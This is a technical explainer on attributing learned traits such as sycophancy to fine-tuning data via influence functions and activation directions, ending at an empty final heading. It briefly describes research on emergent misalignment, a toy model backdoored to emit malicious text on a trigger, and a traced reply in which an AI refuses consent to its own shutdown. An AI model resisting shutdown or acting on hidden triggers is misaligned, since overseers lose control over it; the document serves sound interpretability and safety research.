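# Attributing a learned concept to training data with activation directions

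## What training data attribution asks, and why aim it at a concept

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behavior of a trained model. Most work starts from one prediction or piece of generated text and ranks training examples by their contribution to it. A more recent variant starts from a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and looks for the examples that strengthened it across the model's outputs.

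In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, in this case medical questions and answers. Half of the answers were sound and half were dangerous. One dangerous answer told a diabetic that skipping every third insulin dose might help the pancreas to recover. After fine-tuning, the model gave more sycophantic answers. Training data attribution aims to identify which examples caused this change. The dangerous half is the most likely cause, but Kowal and colleagues found that some bad examples produce worse models than others.

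Training uses the loss and its gradient. The loss on an example is a number that is large when the model gives the example's response a low probability. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters a little way against the gradient to reduce the loss.

### From retraining to the influence function

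The ideal way to measure one example's contribution is to remove it, repeat the fine-tuning, and measure how much the model's sycophancy changes. For a dataset of ten thousand examples, this takes ten thousand training runs, and more in practice, because one example's effect is tiny compared with the random variation between runs. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure as too computationally demanding to be practical. The paper also objects to it in principle, because deleting one of several near-copies of an example is likely to change nothing, even though the copies together matter a good deal.

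Influence functions replace the training runs with calculus. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z at parameters θ, and θ* for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the n training examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε:

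θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, and the left side therefore has a zero derivative with respect to ε as well. Taking that derivative at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes curvature: where the loss is nearly flat, a small push from one example moves the parameters a long way. The last step is the chain rule. For any quantity φ that depends smoothly on the parameters, the influence of z on φ is

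I(z, φ) = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying by 1/n estimates the effect of adding a second copy of z, and multiplying by −1/n the effect of removing it.

A one-parameter example illustrates the estimate. Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted to ten numbers whose mean is 5 by minimising the average of ½(θ − zᵢ)². The best θ is the mean, and H is 1. For the data point 8, the gradient is 5 − 8 = −3, so the formula predicts that adding a second copy of it will raise θ by 3/10 = 0.3. The true rise is 0.27. The two differ because the formula is a linear approximation around the current solution, while the true response is curved.

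In most uses, φ is the loss on one test output, so a negative score marks a training example that made that output more likely. But the derivation only requires φ to be differentiable, so we can attribute a concept to training data by choosing a differentiable φ that measures the concept.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a unique minimum, but a large neural network has no unique minimum, and training usually stops before reaching one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) therefore replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, and adds a small constant λ to the diagonal, called damping. The resulting matrix always has an inverse. The score now approximates what happens if the loss on z falls while the parameters and outputs stay close to their trained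 values. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this local quantity, but they leave open how well it captures a full training run.

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov did retrain, on a much smaller scale, in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on 10,000 sentence pairs to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. Removing the 10% of examples with the most positive influence on a prediction and retraining lowered the model's confidence in that prediction by 11.62% on average, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.13%. This result supports the ranking of large groups of examples in a small classifier, but it is weak evidence for the score of any single example.

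### Approximating the Hessian, or avoiding it

For a model with seven billion parameters, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. Older methods compute the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient iteratively, often over thousands of steps that each take at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC).

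EK-FAC uses the structure of the network to approximate the Hessian. Each layer of a language model multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and passes on the result, called its activation. The gradient for one weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the incoming activation and the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. The method first ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the Hessian per layer. It then treats the two vectors as statistically independent, so each block breaks into two small matrices, one of average products of activations and one of average products of output gradients. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert the block. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the full block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two small matrices have about 17 million each.

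The method so far is standard K-FAC. The "eigenvalue correction" keeps the directions that the two small matrices define but remeasures how much gradients vary along each one. This corrects part of the error caused by assuming independence.

Grosse and colleagues applied this approximation to models with up to 52 billion parameters, with accuracy close to that of the iterative methods. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compares methods on a tiny language model, with about 1.6 million parameters in its layers, and reports that EK-FAC offered the best trade-off between accuracy and compute. Computing ∇φᵀH⁻¹ once per target, then taking its dot product with the gradient of each training example, also saves time.

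TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, does without the Hessian because it asks a different question: how much did the test loss fall at the steps that used example z? If a step of size η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), the loss on a test example z′ falls by roughly η ∇L(z′)·∇L(z). Summing over the saved checkpoints of the training run (snapshots of the parameters) gives the score:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(z′, θₜ)

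A positive score means that z helped. Up to sign and scale, each term is an influence function with the identity matrix in place of H. On a small digit classifier, the first-order estimate of the change in loss from a step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. However, the theory is cleanest when training uses plain gradient descent on one example at a time, an assumption that *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls unrealistic in practice. Using only a few checkpoints may also reduce accuracy, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

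LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, designed for choosing fine-tuning data, adapts TracIn to the way people train language models. Most use the Adam optimizer, which rescales each gradient by a running record of earlier ones, so LESS compares the gradient of a target example with the update that Adam would make for a training example. It proceeds as follows:

1. Fine-tune briefly on a random 5% of the data with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and save a checkpoint after each of four passes.
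2. At each checkpoint, compute the Adam update for every training example and the gradient for the target examples, and compress both to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
3. Take the cosine similarity of the two, weight it by the learning rate, and add up over checkpoints.

LESS uses the cosine because the gradient of a long response averages over many tokens (words or pieces of words) and comes out smaller, so plain dot products favour short examples. Training on the 5% of examples that LESS ranked highest, from a pool of about 270,000, often produced a better model for the target task than training on the whole pool. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) treats the scores simply as a similarity matrix between target and training examples, which is fair because LESS measures how similar their gradients are.

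### One output carries more than the trait

All these methods need a target, usually a particular text. Suppose φ is the loss on one flattering reply to a question about insulin. The gradient of φ adds up contributions from every token of the reply, but only a few of those tokens express the flattery. The rest reflect the medical topic, the phrasing and the layout. A training example that raises the probability of "insulin" can therefore score well even if it contains no flattery. This is Kowal and colleagues' main criticism of standard influence functions. They argue that sycophantic replies can take so many forms that one reply represents sycophancy poorly. Averaging over several replies only partly helps, because replies to similar questions share a topic and the average keeps whatever they share.

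To fix this, they propose Concept Influence, which sets φ to the activation along a concept direction, a fixed vector in one layer's activation space that represents the trait.

How good is the evidence for the complaint? Kowal and colleagues cite two older studies, and neither fits it exactly.

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned a model on sentences that state known facts, then tested how well different methods could find the sentences that state a given fact. They scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a true source always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. BM25, a search formula that counts shared words and does not use the model, scored 77.55. The best attribution result, from a combination of TracIn and similarity of activations, was 67.66, even though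 each method only had to rank a short list that was certain to contain the true sources.

BM25's win does not show that the attribution methods were also counting words. The query and the true source share names in this dataset, which favours BM25. When Akyürek and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of invented facts, with several spellings for each entity, TracIn scored 100 and BM25 scored 87.69. Two of their other findings bear more directly on whether attribution methods just match words. The methods tended to retrieve examples with the same answer as the query, and both TracIn and activation similarity worked best at the embedding layer, which is closest to the raw words. The study did not test influence functions with a Hessian because they required too much computation.

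The study by Han and colleagues did use the Hessian, but it supports the complaint less than Kowal and colleagues suggest when they cite it. Kowal and colleagues describe its most influential examples as sharing wording with the test input, but Han and colleagues measured the overlap between the first and second sentences within each training example. The top examples looked quite unlike the test input but shared a structure with it, which is closer to an abstract match than to a surface one. The study's results on sentiment, where the task is to tell praise from criticism, fit the complaint better, because training examples that contained the test sentence's most telling word generally had more influence.

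Whether attribution finds passages related in meaning also depends on model size. Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to its own shutdown. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 training passages all shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the reply and dealt with loneliness, survival and farewell. Even large models remained somewhat sensitive to form, since a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in reverse order. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters, between these two sizes, so surface matching is a reasonable concern there but not certain.

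### Emergent misalignment and the trait score

The worry is greatest when the harmful training data and the harmful behaviour have no topic in common. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on narrowly flawed data, such as computer code with security holes, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Kowal and colleagues induced it with four datasets covering medical advice, code, political opinions and school arithmetic, each half sound and half flawed. In one arithmetic example, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The flawed answer doubles 48 instead of halving it, giving a total of 144 instead of 72. If a model trained on such answers responds maliciously to a question about revenge, an investigator will not find the arithmetic examples by looking for words they share with the response.

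Kowal and colleagues measure the change with a trait score. A second language model, the judge, rates from 0 to 100 how strongly a response shows a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. Qwen2.5-7B scores about 5 for sycophancy before any fine-tuning, so only the rise above that level needs explaining.

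The trait score is awkward to use as φ because it depends on the parameters only through sampled text and a separate judge model's rating of that text. Attribution needs a differentiable substitute, either the loss on chosen outputs or the activation along a direction. Experimenters use the trait score afterwards, when they retrain without the top-ranked examples and score the retrained model's outputs with the same judge.

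## How a concept direction is built by averaging activations, and tested

Concept Influence needs a vector that represents the trait. The most common way to get one is to compare the model's activations on responses that show the trait with its activations on responses that do not. This is the difference of means:

1. Collect a group of responses that show the trait, S⁺, and a group that do not, S⁻.
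2. Feed each response through the model together with its prompt, and record the activation at one chosen layer for every token of the response.
3. Average over those tokens, so that each response i becomes a single vector aᵢ.
4. Average the vectors in each group, and subtract the second average from the first.

v = (1/|S⁺|) Σ_{i∈S⁺} aᵢ − (1/|S⁻|) Σ_{j∈S⁻} aⱼ

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a flattering response has three tokens with activations (2, 0), (3, 2) and (4, 4), which average to (3, 2). A second flattering response averages to (5, 4), and two plain responses average to (1, 2) and (3, 4). The group means are (4, 3) and (2, 3), and subtracting the plain mean from the flattering mean gives v = (2, 0). A response's score is its projection onto this direction, which is the dot product of its average activation with v scaled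 to length 1, or (1, 0). The flattering responses project to 3 and 5, and the plain ones to 1 and 3.

If both groups answer the same prompts, subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same v. Anything a prompt adds equally to both activations cancels out. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) writes the formula as an average of paired differences, but it uses multiple-choice questions and reads the activation at the answer letter instead of averaging over a response. Averaging over a response suits a trait like sycophancy, which can run through a whole reply, but it dilutes a trait that shows in only one sentence.

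### Starting from a description of the trait

Persona Vectors, a method published by Runjin Chen and colleagues in July 2025, automates the collection of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes the method. The user supplies the name of a trait and a short description, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy. A language model then writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), with one prompt in each pair calling for the trait and the other suppressing it. The model under study responds under both prompts, and the direction is the mean activation for the responses under the first kind of prompt minus the mean for those under the second.

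Chen and colleagues choose the layer by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activation h while the model generates text:

h ← h + αv

The vector is taken from the layer where steering changes the trait most. In the textbook's example, steering along the "evil" direction with a scale of α = 0.5 makes the model give slightly less ethical advice, and α = 1.5 makes it suggest manipulation and deception.

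Kowal and colleagues used these vectors for "evil" and sycophancy, at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used the same vectors to calculate both Concept Influence and less compute-intensive scores such as projection difference, which is the projection of the training response minus the projection of the model's own response.

This method doesn't require anyone to label examples by hand. However, all the responses in the first group come from a model told to show the trait. The vector therefore represents sycophancy on request, which may look different in the activations from sycophancy that a model acquired in fine-tuning.

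There is some evidence that the method produces distinct vectors for different traits. The textbook reports that Feng and colleagues built ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.843, while vectors from different dimensions were close to perpendicular. The ten traits did not include "evil" or sycophancy, so the vectors for those two could still overlap more.

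### Probes and sparse autoencoder features

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) trains one by logistic regression on activations labelled 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The classifier's weights form the direction. A probe needs the same labels as the difference of means, but it is trained to find the direction that best separates the two groups, while the difference of means uses only their centres.

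In the flattery example, the probe's direction (1, −1) separates the groups perfectly, because both flattering responses score 1 and both plain ones score −1. The difference of means gave one response from each group the same projection, 3. But the second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so it does not itself represent flattery. Subtracting it cancels variation unrelated to flattery. Adding (1, −1) to an activation would also lower the second coordinate, and so would change something other than flattery.

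Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this happens in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within the groups, which describes how responses of the same kind vary. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for that variation, as a probe does. When λ is very large, the result is the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at an equal side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on neutral text, so that no direction could appear better just because it disturbed the model more.

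For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. The directions came from a formula, so the results may not apply to probes trained by logistic regression.

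*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) makes the same choice for a related task, tracing which parts of a model produce a concept. It uses the difference of means from 5,000 examples per group as its target and corrects for covariance only when measuring classification accuracy.

A third source of directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to reconstruct activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit, called a feature, has its own direction in activation space. Training an SAE requires no labels, but someone still has to identify which feature represents sycophancy, and there may be several or none.

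Kowal and colleagues define Concept Influence for both probes and SAE features, but their main experiments use persona vectors as targets. They tried learned features as targets in a toy model with 33 million parameters, which they had trained to produce malicious text whenever a trigger appeared. They compared crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that can span several layers, from before and after that training, and found new features without using any knowledge of the trigger. An investigator could therefore get a target without first naming a trait, which is not possible with a probe or a difference of means.

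### A vector for one behaviour in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, built a direction for a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. They studied the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers release its training data and intermediate checkpoints. A later stage of its training is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two responses to each prompt. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, although it refused the same requests without the instruction.

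To isolate this behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri had another language model write 8,000 prompts across 20 categories of harm. They sampled responses from the checkpoints before and after DPO, with and without an added instruction, and a judge model rated how toxic the responses were. They kept a prompt only if the later checkpoint gave toxic responses with the instruction and the responses in the other three conditions all scored zero, which left 150 prompts. This filter ties the vector to a behaviour that DPO introduced and that the added instruction triggers.

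For each of the 150 prompts, they paired a harmful response from the later checkpoint with a harmless one from the earlier checkpoint. They ran both responses through the earlier checkpoint, averaged each response's activations over its tokens, and took the difference between the two averages. They call the mean of the 150 differences the probing vector, though it is a difference of means and not a trained probe.

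Using the same checkpoint for both activations seems to matter. When Xiao and Aranguri instead took the harmful response's activation from the later checkpoint, the resulting vector had cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96 with the original across layers, but it steered less well. This is probably because it also includes whatever else DPO changed in the activations.

They chose the layer by steering the earlier checkpoint at each layer from 16 to 26. Layers 19 and 20 worked best, and they used layer 20. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers choose by a statistical measure instead. *Sweep Less, Steer More* describes one such measure, which is how well the two groups separate when projected onto the difference of means. This takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate text, but it may favour a layer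 where the concept is easy to read but hard to change. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth. In a later sweep, probing accuracy there was within 0.004 of the best layer's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the final steering check, Xiao and Aranguri added the vector to layer 20 of the earlier checkpoint at strength 2.0. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to 29% on requests with an added instruction, but hardly changed on harmful requests without one. Both rates should have risen if the vector represented a general willingness to comply. The alternative vector, built with activations from both checkpoints, raised compliance to only 19% on requests with an added instruction.

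DPO itself produced harmful responses only about 7% of the time on the main test prompts, so steering at this strength probably pushes the model further than training did. The steering check shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that DPO produced it through that direction. Retraining OLMo 2 without the examples that the vector ranked highest also reduced the behaviour, which is more direct evidence on that question.

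Choosing the layer by its steering effect makes that effect look better than it would on fresh prompts. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) guards against this by fixing the direction, layer, position and strength before the test. It also steers with random vectors of the same length, to see how much of the change any vector of that length would cause.

### What else the average picks up

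Subtracting the means removes only what the two groups have in common. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the groups often differ in length, syntax, wording, answer format and framing, and that these differences can end up in the direction.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how a skewed mix of topics affects concept directions. For ten concepts, they built directions from two sets of examples of equal size. One set had a natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single cluster of topics. The direction from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency and relevance, was 0.565 for the natural set and 0.306 for the skewed set.

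If u is a vector of length 1 that represents the topic, subtracting the part of v that lies along it removes the confound:

v′ = v − (v·u) u

This raised the score to 0.583, but the investigator has to know about the confound and have labels for it. Xenos and colleagues' own method, which doesn't need topic labels, scored 0.543 on the skewed set. It compares the target with other concepts and keeps the directions along which the target's activations vary more than the other concepts' activations do. Their basic direction runs from the average of all the concepts to the target, so the test doesn't show how much topic information would end up in a vector built from paired responses to the same prompts.

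Pairing by prompt controls for topic, but not for length or style. In Xiao and Aranguri's pairs, the harmful response always came from the later checkpoint. They found elsewhere that this checkpoint used bold type about six times as often as the earlier one and wrote longer replies to greetings. Their vector may therefore partly represent formatting and verbosity. The steering check probably wouldn't detect this, since a tendency to use bold type is unlikely to make a model comply with harmful requests. A ranking of training data is more likely to be affected, because an example could score well just because its preferred response is longer or more heavily formatted. The later checkpoint usually refuses even on the test prompts, so both responses could be drawn from it, which would remove the difference between checkpoints. Matching the responses in each pair on length and format would also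 help.

Another control measures how much surface features explain by themselves. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses activations to predict how a model resolves conflicting instructions. Its best probe reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.97, but a classifier given only surface features, such as the type of instruction, reaches 0.80. The activations therefore add 17 percentage points, far less than the probe's gain over chance.

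An average can also hide several behaviours. Suppose harmful compliance takes two forms, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5). A training example that points along (1, 0) matches the first form exactly, but its cosine similarity with the average is only 0.71. An example that points along (1, 1) matches neither form exactly and scores a perfect 1. To avoid this, Xiao and Aranguri tried keeping all 150 difference vectors as a bank and giving each training example d, with its own difference vector v_d, its best match:

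score(d) = maxᵢ cos(v_d, vᵢ)

Taking the maximum reverses the order in the two-form case, scoring the first example 1 and the second 0.71. But with 150 vectors, there are many chances for an unusual prompt or a noisy pair to produce a high score. In practice all the scores were positive, so their sign no longer shows which examples push against the behaviour. Comparing this ranking with the one from the average, and reading the examples on which they disagree, would show whether averaging has hidden anything.

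A direction that cleanly separates the groups may still have no effect on what the model does. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer, then removed them from the activations of three models. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, even though the 0.632 direction predicted the behaviour significantly better than chance. Removing the strongest, at 0.778, cut the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but the results show why statistical significance is not enough to establish that a direction affects behaviour. The control is to add or remove the direction and measure the behaviour.

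## Theory: influence on a direction instead of on an output

A direction v that has passed these checks can become the target of an influence function. Kowal and colleagues put the activation along v in place of the loss on a test output:

f_v(x) = v · a(x)

Here x is the query, which consists of a prompt and a response, and a(x) is the model's activation on x at layer ℓ, the layer that v comes from. The definition does not specify which tokens a(x) covers. Averaging over the response tokens would match the averaging that produced the persona vectors.

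This target is differentiable, because v is a constant and a(x) changes smoothly with the parameters. The influence of training example z is therefore

I_v(z) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A summary by Kowal and colleagues describes the new ingredient as "the gradient of a semantic concept vector". Strictly, v has no gradient, since it is fixed. The gradient belongs to the activation, and the chain rule gives it as

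∇f_v(x) = J(x)ᵀ v

where J(x), the Jacobian, lists how fast each entry of a(x) changes with each parameter.

With the minus sign, a positive I_v(z) means that giving z more weight raises the activation along v. Kowal and colleagues leave the minus sign out of their definition of Concept Influence, and on the training side they write the gradient of the network f instead of the loss L. If f stood for the log-probability of the training response, which is minus the loss, the two changes would cancel. But their next equations use the loss and still have no minus sign. Taken literally, these equations would give the highest rank to the examples that most suppress the trait. The experiments probably used the right sign, since removing the top-ranked examples lowered the trait score. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) derives the same kind of score for other internal targets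 and keeps the minus sign.

To make comparisons simple, let a positive score always mean that z strengthens the target. For Concept Influence, this is the formula above. For ordinary influence, the target becomes the log-probability of the test output z′ instead of its loss, so the two minus signs cancel:

I_out(z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

### The procedure and its published settings

An investigator who has a fine-tuned model, its training data and a direction v proceeds as follows:

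1. Sample responses from the fine-tuned model, and have a judge model give each one a trait score.
2. Keep the K responses with the highest scores.
3. Compute ∇f_v for each of them, and average the K gradients.
4. Multiply the average by H⁻¹, using the EK-FAC approximation.
5. For each training example, compute the gradient of its loss, take the dot product with the vector from step 4, and reverse the sign.
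6. Rank the training examples by the result.

The first step takes little extra work, because the experimenters have already sampled and judged these responses to check whether the trait increased. When the trait is rare, it is important to keep only the top few responses, since most responses from a mildly affected model don't show it. Kowal and colleagues report their main results with K = 5 and found little difference when they used only the top response.

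They estimated the EK-FAC matrices from 5,000 training examples of at most 1,536 tokens each and set the damping constant λ to 0.001. This damping prevents H⁻¹ from magnifying any direction more than 1,000 times, even if the loss is flat in that direction.

Each layer of these models has a self-attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Kowal and colleagues computed their scores using only the self-attention weights, which they say gave similar performance with much less memory. Grosse and colleagues used only the MLP weights, so the two sets of published scores cover entirely different parameters. Kowal and colleagues also tried skipping layers to save computation. Scores from only every fifth or sixth layer had a correlation above 0.9 with the all-layer scores in most settings, but only 0.6 to 0.7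 for the medical and arithmetic data. Their main results use the self-attention weights of every layer.

### Only the query side changes

The training gradient ∇L(z) is the same as in ordinary influence, so every token of the training response contributes to it, including tokens that carry only topic or phrasing. Concept Influence removes these contributions only to the extent that they don't affect the activation along v.

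*Concept-TRAK* (2025), a method for image-generating diffusion models, replaces both gradients in the influence formula. The query gradient comes from a measure of how probable the target concept is given a partly noisy image, and the training gradient comes from a measure of how close the model's predicted image is to the training image. The formula then combines the two gradients as usual.

Chen, Luo and Pan change the query and also restrict the parameters. For example, to trace which data shaped a single neuron, they propose using the neuron's activation on inputs that should trigger it as the query, and counting only the weights that lead into and out of that neuron. They estimate the curvature over the same weights to keep out noise from the rest of the network. This suits a component with its own weights, which a trait direction lacks. Many layers contribute to the activation along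 a trait direction, so Concept Influence has to include them all.

Changing only the query still alters the scores considerably. On three of the four datasets that Kowal and colleagues used, Concept Influence scores correlated with ordinary influence scores at only 0.37 to 0.45.

### A worked example with one linear layer

A single linear layer shows where the difference comes from. Let a = Wx, where x is now the vector that enters the layer and W is a 2 × 2 matrix of weights, and let H be the identity matrix. Write g for the gradient of a loss with respect to the activation a. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is then the outer product g xᵀ, and the gradient of f_v is v x_testᵀ. The dot product of two outer products splits into two factors:

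I_out(z) = (g_test · g_train) × (x_test · x_train)

I_v(z) = −(v · g_train) × (x_test · x_train)

Suppose the first coordinate of the activation represents flattery and the second represents the topic of insulin, so v = (1, 0). The query is a flattering reply about insulin, with x_test = (1, 0) and g_test = (−1, −4). Both entries of g_test are negative, so raising either coordinate lowers the loss on this reply, but raising the topic coordinate lowers it four times as fast. This is plausible if far more of the reply's tokens are about insulin than express flattery.

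Training example A is a flattering reply about something else. It has g = (−2, 0), so training on it raises only the first coordinate. Example C is a plain answer about insulin, with g = (0, −1), and raises only the second. Both have x = (1, 0), so the second factor is 1 and the scores are:

| Training example | g | Ordinary influence | Concept Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flattery, other topic | (−2, 0) | (−1)(−2) + (−4)(0) = 2 | −[(1)(−2) + (0)(0)] = 2 |
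| C: insulin, no flattery | (0, −1) | (−1)(0) + (−4)(−1) = 4 | −[(1)(0) + (0)(−1)] = 0 |

Ordinary influence ranks the insulin answer first, and Concept Influence ranks the flattering one first.

The two formulas differ only in that −v replaces g_test. The same is true in a deep network for all the weights that feed into layer ℓ. Concept Influence is ordinary influence with −v in place of the gradient that reaches layer ℓ from the layers above. This removes the topic, but it also discards the information in g_test about how much each direction of the activation affects the output. If the second coordinate were a form of flattery that v did not capture, a score of 0 for example C would be a mistake.

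C's score is exactly zero only because H is the identity. Write P and Q for the layer's two K-FAC matrices, P for the incoming activations and Q for the output gradients. The score becomes

I_v(z) = −(vᵀ Q⁻¹ g_train) × (x_testᵀ P⁻¹ x_train)

Let P be the identity and let Q have 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. A now scores 2.67 and C scores −0.67. With this Q, raising both coordinates together increases the loss on the rest of the training data more than raising one and lowering the other, so when C pushes the topic coordinate up, the flattery coordinate ends up slightly lower. The ranking is unchanged here, but an example can affect a trait even if it has no component along v.

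### Learning above the chosen layer

f_v does not depend on any weights above layer ℓ, so its gradient there is zero. Since EK-FAC also ignores interactions between layers, whatever a training example changes in those weights adds nothing to its score. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, so targets at layers 20 and 16 leave out more than a quarter of one model and half of the other. Suppose fine-tuning doesn't change the flattery activation, but the upper layers learn to turn the same activation into more flattering words. A training example that taught only this would score zero.

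In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) track both kinds of learning. They study when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request, and measure its tendency to refuse by the log-probability of "I can't". They first fit a linear formula that predicts this log-probability from 75 SAE features at layer 10. Then they take one gradient step on a training example and record how the features and the log-probability change on a set of evaluation prompts. The log-probability can change even if the features hardly do, and Concept Influence would miss such a change.

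Their formula captures only part of what drives refusal. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it predicted whether the model would refuse with 63.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the two measurements don't depend on how well the formula fits, so an investigator could still use them. The investigator could take a single training step on a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring examples, then compare the change in f_v with the change in the log-probability of responses that show the trait. This would show whether much of the learning happens above layer ℓ.

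The best defence of the method is that the upper layers may hold less of the learning that matters for a trait. Grosse and colleagues broke ordinary influence down by layer and found that it was spread about evenly on average, but the kind of match differed. Influential passages in the lowest and highest layers had tokens similar to the query's, while the most abstract matches came from the middle layers. Leaving out the top layers would then mostly discard matches based on surface similarity, which Concept Influence is supposed to avoid anyway. This evidence comes from pretrained models, not fine-tuned ones, and it supports using layer 20 of Qwen more than layer 16 of Llama, because Llama's middle layers extend above layer 16. Summing f_v over several layers, each with its own direction, would cover more of the network.

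### A fixed direction and a moving concept

Concept Influence treats v as a constant, but training can change how a model represents a concept. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction that represents refusal while instruction fine-tuning three language models on a mixture of logic problems and general dialogue. It recomputed the direction at successive checkpoints and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction drifted in all three models, with the largest shift early on, for example within the first of ten passes through the data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tune for only one pass, but that may be enough for the direction to drift. It is unknown whether the directions for "evil" and sycophancy drift as much as the one for refusal.

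If v depends on the parameters, the product rule gives two terms:

d(v · a)/dε = v · da/dε + a · dv/dε

Concept Influence estimates the first term, the change in the activation along the old direction, but leaves out the second, the change in the direction itself. Even if we ignore the second term, an outdated v gives the wrong scores. In the linear example, if the direction that represents flattery is (0.8, 0.6) after fine-tuning instead of (1, 0), example A should score 1.6 instead of 2, and C should score 0.6 instead of 0.

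Much of this problem is easy to fix, because an influence function estimates a small change around the trained model. The vector v only has to represent the concept in that model and its close neighbours, so it can vary earlier in training. The persona vectors come from the model before fine-tuning, but an investigator can rebuild them from the fine-tuned model and compare the two sets. Drift is not a serious concern if the cosine similarity is close to 1; otherwise, the rebuilt vector is the better target. An investigator can also compute the second term of the product rule, because v is a difference between average activations and each activation has a gradient. This takes an extra backward pass for every response used to build v.

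Neither step helps if fine-tuning completely reorganises the model's representations. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss such changes, because these functions are only accurate near the trained parameters. This is a bigger concern for pretraining than for one pass of LoRA fine-tuning on a small dataset.

### From activation to behaviour

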